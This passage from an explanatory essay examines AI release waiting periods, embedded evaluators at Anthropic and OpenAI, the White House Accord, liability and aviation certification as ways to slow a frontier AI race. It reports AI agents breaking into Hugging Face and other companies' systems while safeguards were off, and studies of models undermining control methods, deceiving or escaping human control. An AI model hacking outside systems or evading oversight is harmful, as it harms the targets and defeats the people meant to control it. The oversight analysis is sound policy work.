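Competitors that agree among themselves to delay products risk breaking competition law, which normally protects customers from such agreements. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law requiring the wait would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

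A law can also spare small companies. Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up that reached the frontier could still sell its model during the wait if it met the other requirements, so the waiting period would not cut off its income. Mandatory tests and audits would probably be a heavier burden, since a small company has less revenue to pay for them. But exempt companies can keep improving at full speed while the leaders wait, so the threshold has to cover them before they catch up.

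Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considers the current leader. Karpf was writing about the September essay, before the 60-to-90-day proposal, but his objection has some force there too. A common delay favours the leader because it keeps the companies in the same order. Without it, a company in second place could overtake a leader that stopped to test alone.

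The wait may not mainly protect incumbents, since the company that has just jumped ahead gives up the most progress by waiting. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also welcomed the September plan within hours, according to Parekh, though Nvidia's chief executive did not. But those four companies are incumbents, and endorsing a general plan is easier than accepting a 60-day wait. The risk of protecting incumbents is more serious if the leading companies also write the rule's details, such as which models it covers.

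### Rivals abroad and the case for a longer wait

A US law would not bind Chinese companies. In the two-firm example, suppose a foreign firm is ready ten days after A and B, and the rule requires A and B to test for 30 days. The foreign firm releases first, on day 10. If it were ready 60 days after A and B, they would still release before it. So a national rule is safest when the countries outside it are behind by more than the required wait.

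If a 60-day wait slows the leading US companies by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it would use up 35 to 69 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies also learn from US models and might slow down too. Amodei thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions if it restricts exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* observes that Amodei combines holding back Chinese development with making a deal with China. The deal would include a shared limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. If China accepted the deal and others could verify compliance, the fourth premise would fail for the main foreign rivals as well.

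The AI Futures Project is concerned that the wait is far too short. Lifland expects that it will take many years of slower progress to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. No US lead is that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

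They also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would provide less than that. Häggström makes a similar point about Anthropic's version. He supposes that there are six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

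Besides lengthening the wait, rules can gain time by capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable, much like the common rule in Gan's model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland (Lifland's username) and romeo (2026) judge a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while most of the benefits of a waiting period come later. But they think the two are close enough in value that if governments are clearly more willing to adopt one, campaigners should push for that one.

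## Evaluators and authorities outside the race

Somebody has to check that companies obey a waiting period or a cap on computing power. A company's own managers are poorly placed to do this, because their company loses first-mover value while it waits. An outsider who gains nothing from speed has less reason to cut a check short. If the outsider controls the check, the person deciding can no longer skip it, as the argument's third premise assumes they can. Making the company pay for the harm it causes weakens the second premise instead, because each check then saves the company more.

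Outsiders can have the power to see what a company is doing, publish what they find, delay a release or forbid it. They often have only some of these powers.

| Outsider | See | Publish | Delay | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Almost as much as employees | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No | No |
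| US bank examiners | Yes | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| US aviation regulator | Yes, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them.

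Evaluators' access to the models companies run internally matters because companies may run them differently from the public versions. Gioino reports that OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Testing only the public versions would have revealed little about either danger.

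Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have desks and equipment at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

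METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic had looser limits on redaction, probably because much of the work predated the October announcement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing. Because Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, competition limited what METR could publish even though METR doesn't compete with anyone.

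OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find out how well they detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. These short projects can answer specific questions, but the assessors will be gone when OpenAI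 trains its next models, unless it invites them back.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. By 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to establish whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had not had the right to say so, the public might have mistaken an inconclusive study for a reassuring one.

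### Access that a company can withdraw

None of the announced terms let an evaluator stop or delay a release. The companies also choose which evaluators to admit, which is why the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan thinks testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected how METR ran the exercise.

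*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks the independence standards for accountants would disqualify many METR employees. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to rule out.

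METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, but it still published its view that Anthropic might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Expelling evaluators after a critical report would also embarrass Anthropic, at least while the public is paying attention. However, outsiders can't tell whether METR softened other findings.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. A bank can't expel its examiners, and they can order it to stop a dangerous practice. But examiners don't always use their authority in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

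Bank examiners also have rules to enforce, but Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Even an evaluator with full access and a legal right to stop releases would have to decide how much danger is too much. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent to compare easily. She added that testing a model by itself may miss what it can do with better surrounding software.

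Governments could reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies by paying the evaluators and guaranteeing their access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal for such support by 15 December.

### What governments can require before a release

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before a wider launch. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request arose from concerns about cybersecurity and from conversations with the White House offices for cyber policy and science policy.

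Officials earn nothing from selling GPT-5.6 sooner, so they have less reason than OpenAI to hurry. They may be too slow, though, because the public will blame them for a cyberattack they could have prevented, but rarely for a useful product that arrived late. The hospital manager who feared blame only for crashes tested too long for the same reason. Approving individual customers also lets officials favour some businesses over others. A request to one company doesn't delay its rivals, who gain ground in the meantime.

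Other US arrangements for testing before release, including the 30-day review created in June, are also mostly voluntary. Since 2024, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it early access to models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to get the state's permission before releasing a model. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a dangerous model trained with less could be exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the first worked example, a 30-day test cost the company $21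 million at a half-life of 90 days, so a $1 million fine would not change its decision. The law does make it harder to skip a test secretly, because a false report is itself a violation.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. Developers do not need approval before a release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue. The Commission can also require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This power applies only in Europe and comes too late to prevent harm in the first days after release.

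### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

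- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that confirms the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

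The Accord gives an auditor the power to inspect, but it does not require the auditor to publish anything, and it does not let the auditor hold back a release. The board committee could hold one back, but directors answer to shareholders, who profit if the company gets ahead.

Gan makes a different objection, which would apply even if every company obeyed the Accord perfectly. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up. In the three-lab model described earlier, suppose the audits lead every lab to spend more of its computing power on safety:

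| Computing power spent on safety | Computing power racing labs spend on research | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

When each step becomes safer, labs take the steps faster. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

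Even so, a fall from 75 to 54 percent would be very large, and the audits could be worth having even if they slowed nobody down. Gan also leaves out how well the audits work. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a board to delay, which would limit speed in practice.

The result also depends on labs never responding to each other. Auditors could support the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model by revealing each company's hidden progress, but the Accord doesn't require them to report to anyone except the company they audit. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but Gan points out that each company could still set its own speed.

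### Trading halts

Stock exchanges already have a way to stop all traders at once. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below its previous close, all US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 percent. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. Exchanges also pause trading in an individual stock for five minutes when its price gets stuck at the edge of its permitted range.

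The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. A much shorter pause may have helped on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. An automatic system in Chicago stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Five seconds is at least half a million times the usual winning margin in a latency race, but no firm lost its place, because nobody could trade.

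Exchanges earn money from trading, so they lose revenue during a halt. An exchange that halted alone would also lose business to the others, so the market-wide rule covers them all. The trigger is a published number, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether stopping is worth the expense.

Trading halts have side effects. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold shares, and the pauses made it harder for traders to bring the funds' prices back in line with the shares'. Traders may also sell sooner if they expect a halt to trap them, for the same reason that firms in a preemption game release early. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt with triggers at 5 and 7 percent. The halt closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening,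 and the regulator then suspended the scheme. Prices might have kept falling anyway, but the two triggers were so close together that traders had good reason to sell quickly after the first.

A similar rule for AI might pause training at every leading company after a model broke into outside systems. But there would be no published number for judging whether an incident was serious enough, and training doesn't all go through a single exchange that could halt it. A company that expected a pause might rush to finish its current training run. A pause also starts only after something has gone wrong, so it can limit a harm that is still growing, but it can't replace a check beforehand when the harm would be irreversible.

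### Making the company pay

Liability leaves the decision with the company but makes a bad decision more expensive. In the first worked example, a product had a 5 percent chance of a serious fault, a check caught 60 percent of such faults, and a missed fault cost the company $500 million. Suppose a missed fault would also cost other people $5 billion, and the company risks losing $100 million of first-mover value by waiting for the check.

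| Company's position | Its loss from a missed fault | What the check saves it | When it keeps a 30-day check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not liable to others | $500 million | $15 million | Half-lives above 128 days |
| Liable, but with only $1 billion to lose | $1 billion | $30 million | Half-lives above 58 days |
| Liable, and able to pay everything | $5.5 billion | $165 million | Any half-life |

A company that can pay for all the harm a fault would cause keeps the safety check however fast its advantage decays. A company with only $1 billion to lose drops it, because bankruptcy limits what victims can collect. If the fault would do $50 billion of harm instead of $5 billion, the check would be ten times as valuable to the public, but this company would have no more financial reason to keep it. Even a rich company may expect to pay less than the full amount, because lawsuits take years and victims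 may struggle to prove which model caused their losses.

Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer covering the $5 billion would have to charge about $250 million to break even without the check, but only $100 million with it. That $150 million saving is more than the company could gain by skipping the check. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the company's testing, and it gains nothing from an early release. However, if insurers charged every company the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to test.

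To set such a premium, insurers need a reasonable estimate of the danger, which is hard to get for a kind of accident that has never happened. They also can't cover unlimited losses. US nuclear law deals with this by requiring each reactor's owner to buy insurance and making all owners contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their reactors.

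The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way around the limit. Courts would award extra damages when a small AI accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, so the company would pay while it still could. Break-ins like those of 2026 might be suitable cases, if courts could agree on how much worse the break-ins might have been.

Liability adds almost no deterrence against the worst harms. In Gan's model, a catastrophe already destroys everything each lab has at stake, and the labs race anyway. Preventing such a harm requires someone with the power to delay the labs or forbid them to proceed.

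### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has all four powers. A manufacturer can't deliver a new type of airliner to US airlines until the FAA has certified its design, and the FAA can ground aircraft that are already flying. The FAA gains nothing if Boeing beats its European rival, Airbus, to market. Commercial flying has become extremely safe under this system, although better engineering and decades of accident investigations also account for much of the improvement.

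The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 with a fatal fault. Airbus had started selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and Boeing launched the MAX the following August to compete with it. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without properly informing key FAA officials. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

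A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the failure. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees, who knew the design better and whose employer wanted the plane approved. An outside authority that can block a product can still fail if the company controls what it sees. AI evaluators have the same problem because they rely on a company's staff to explain its systems, and the company decides what they can access.

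As with Knight Capital's missing limit, the risk of a large loss did not protect Boeing, because its staff underestimated the danger. The grounding cost the company about $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by leaving out a second sensor reading.

Having more than one authority helped. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later, both before the FAA. The MAX did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020. Congress has since tightened the FAA's supervision of the employees who do delegated work.

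The FAA has also limited Boeing's speed directly. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped production at 38 planes a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025. The cap kept Boeing from speeding up in response to a safety improvement, which is how Gan's labs cancel part of the benefit of an audit. But the cap applied only to Boeing, so Airbus could keep expanding.

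Certification like the FAA's would be harder to apply to AI. The Boeing 737 MAX took more than five years from launch to approval, which is tolerable for a plane that airlines may buy for decades, but an AI model can fall behind within months. Engineers also know a great deal about why aircraft fail, and the FAA can test a design against detailed standards that have no equivalent yet for AI. The FAA can ground every plane of a faulty type, but no regulator can recall a model once outsiders have copied it.
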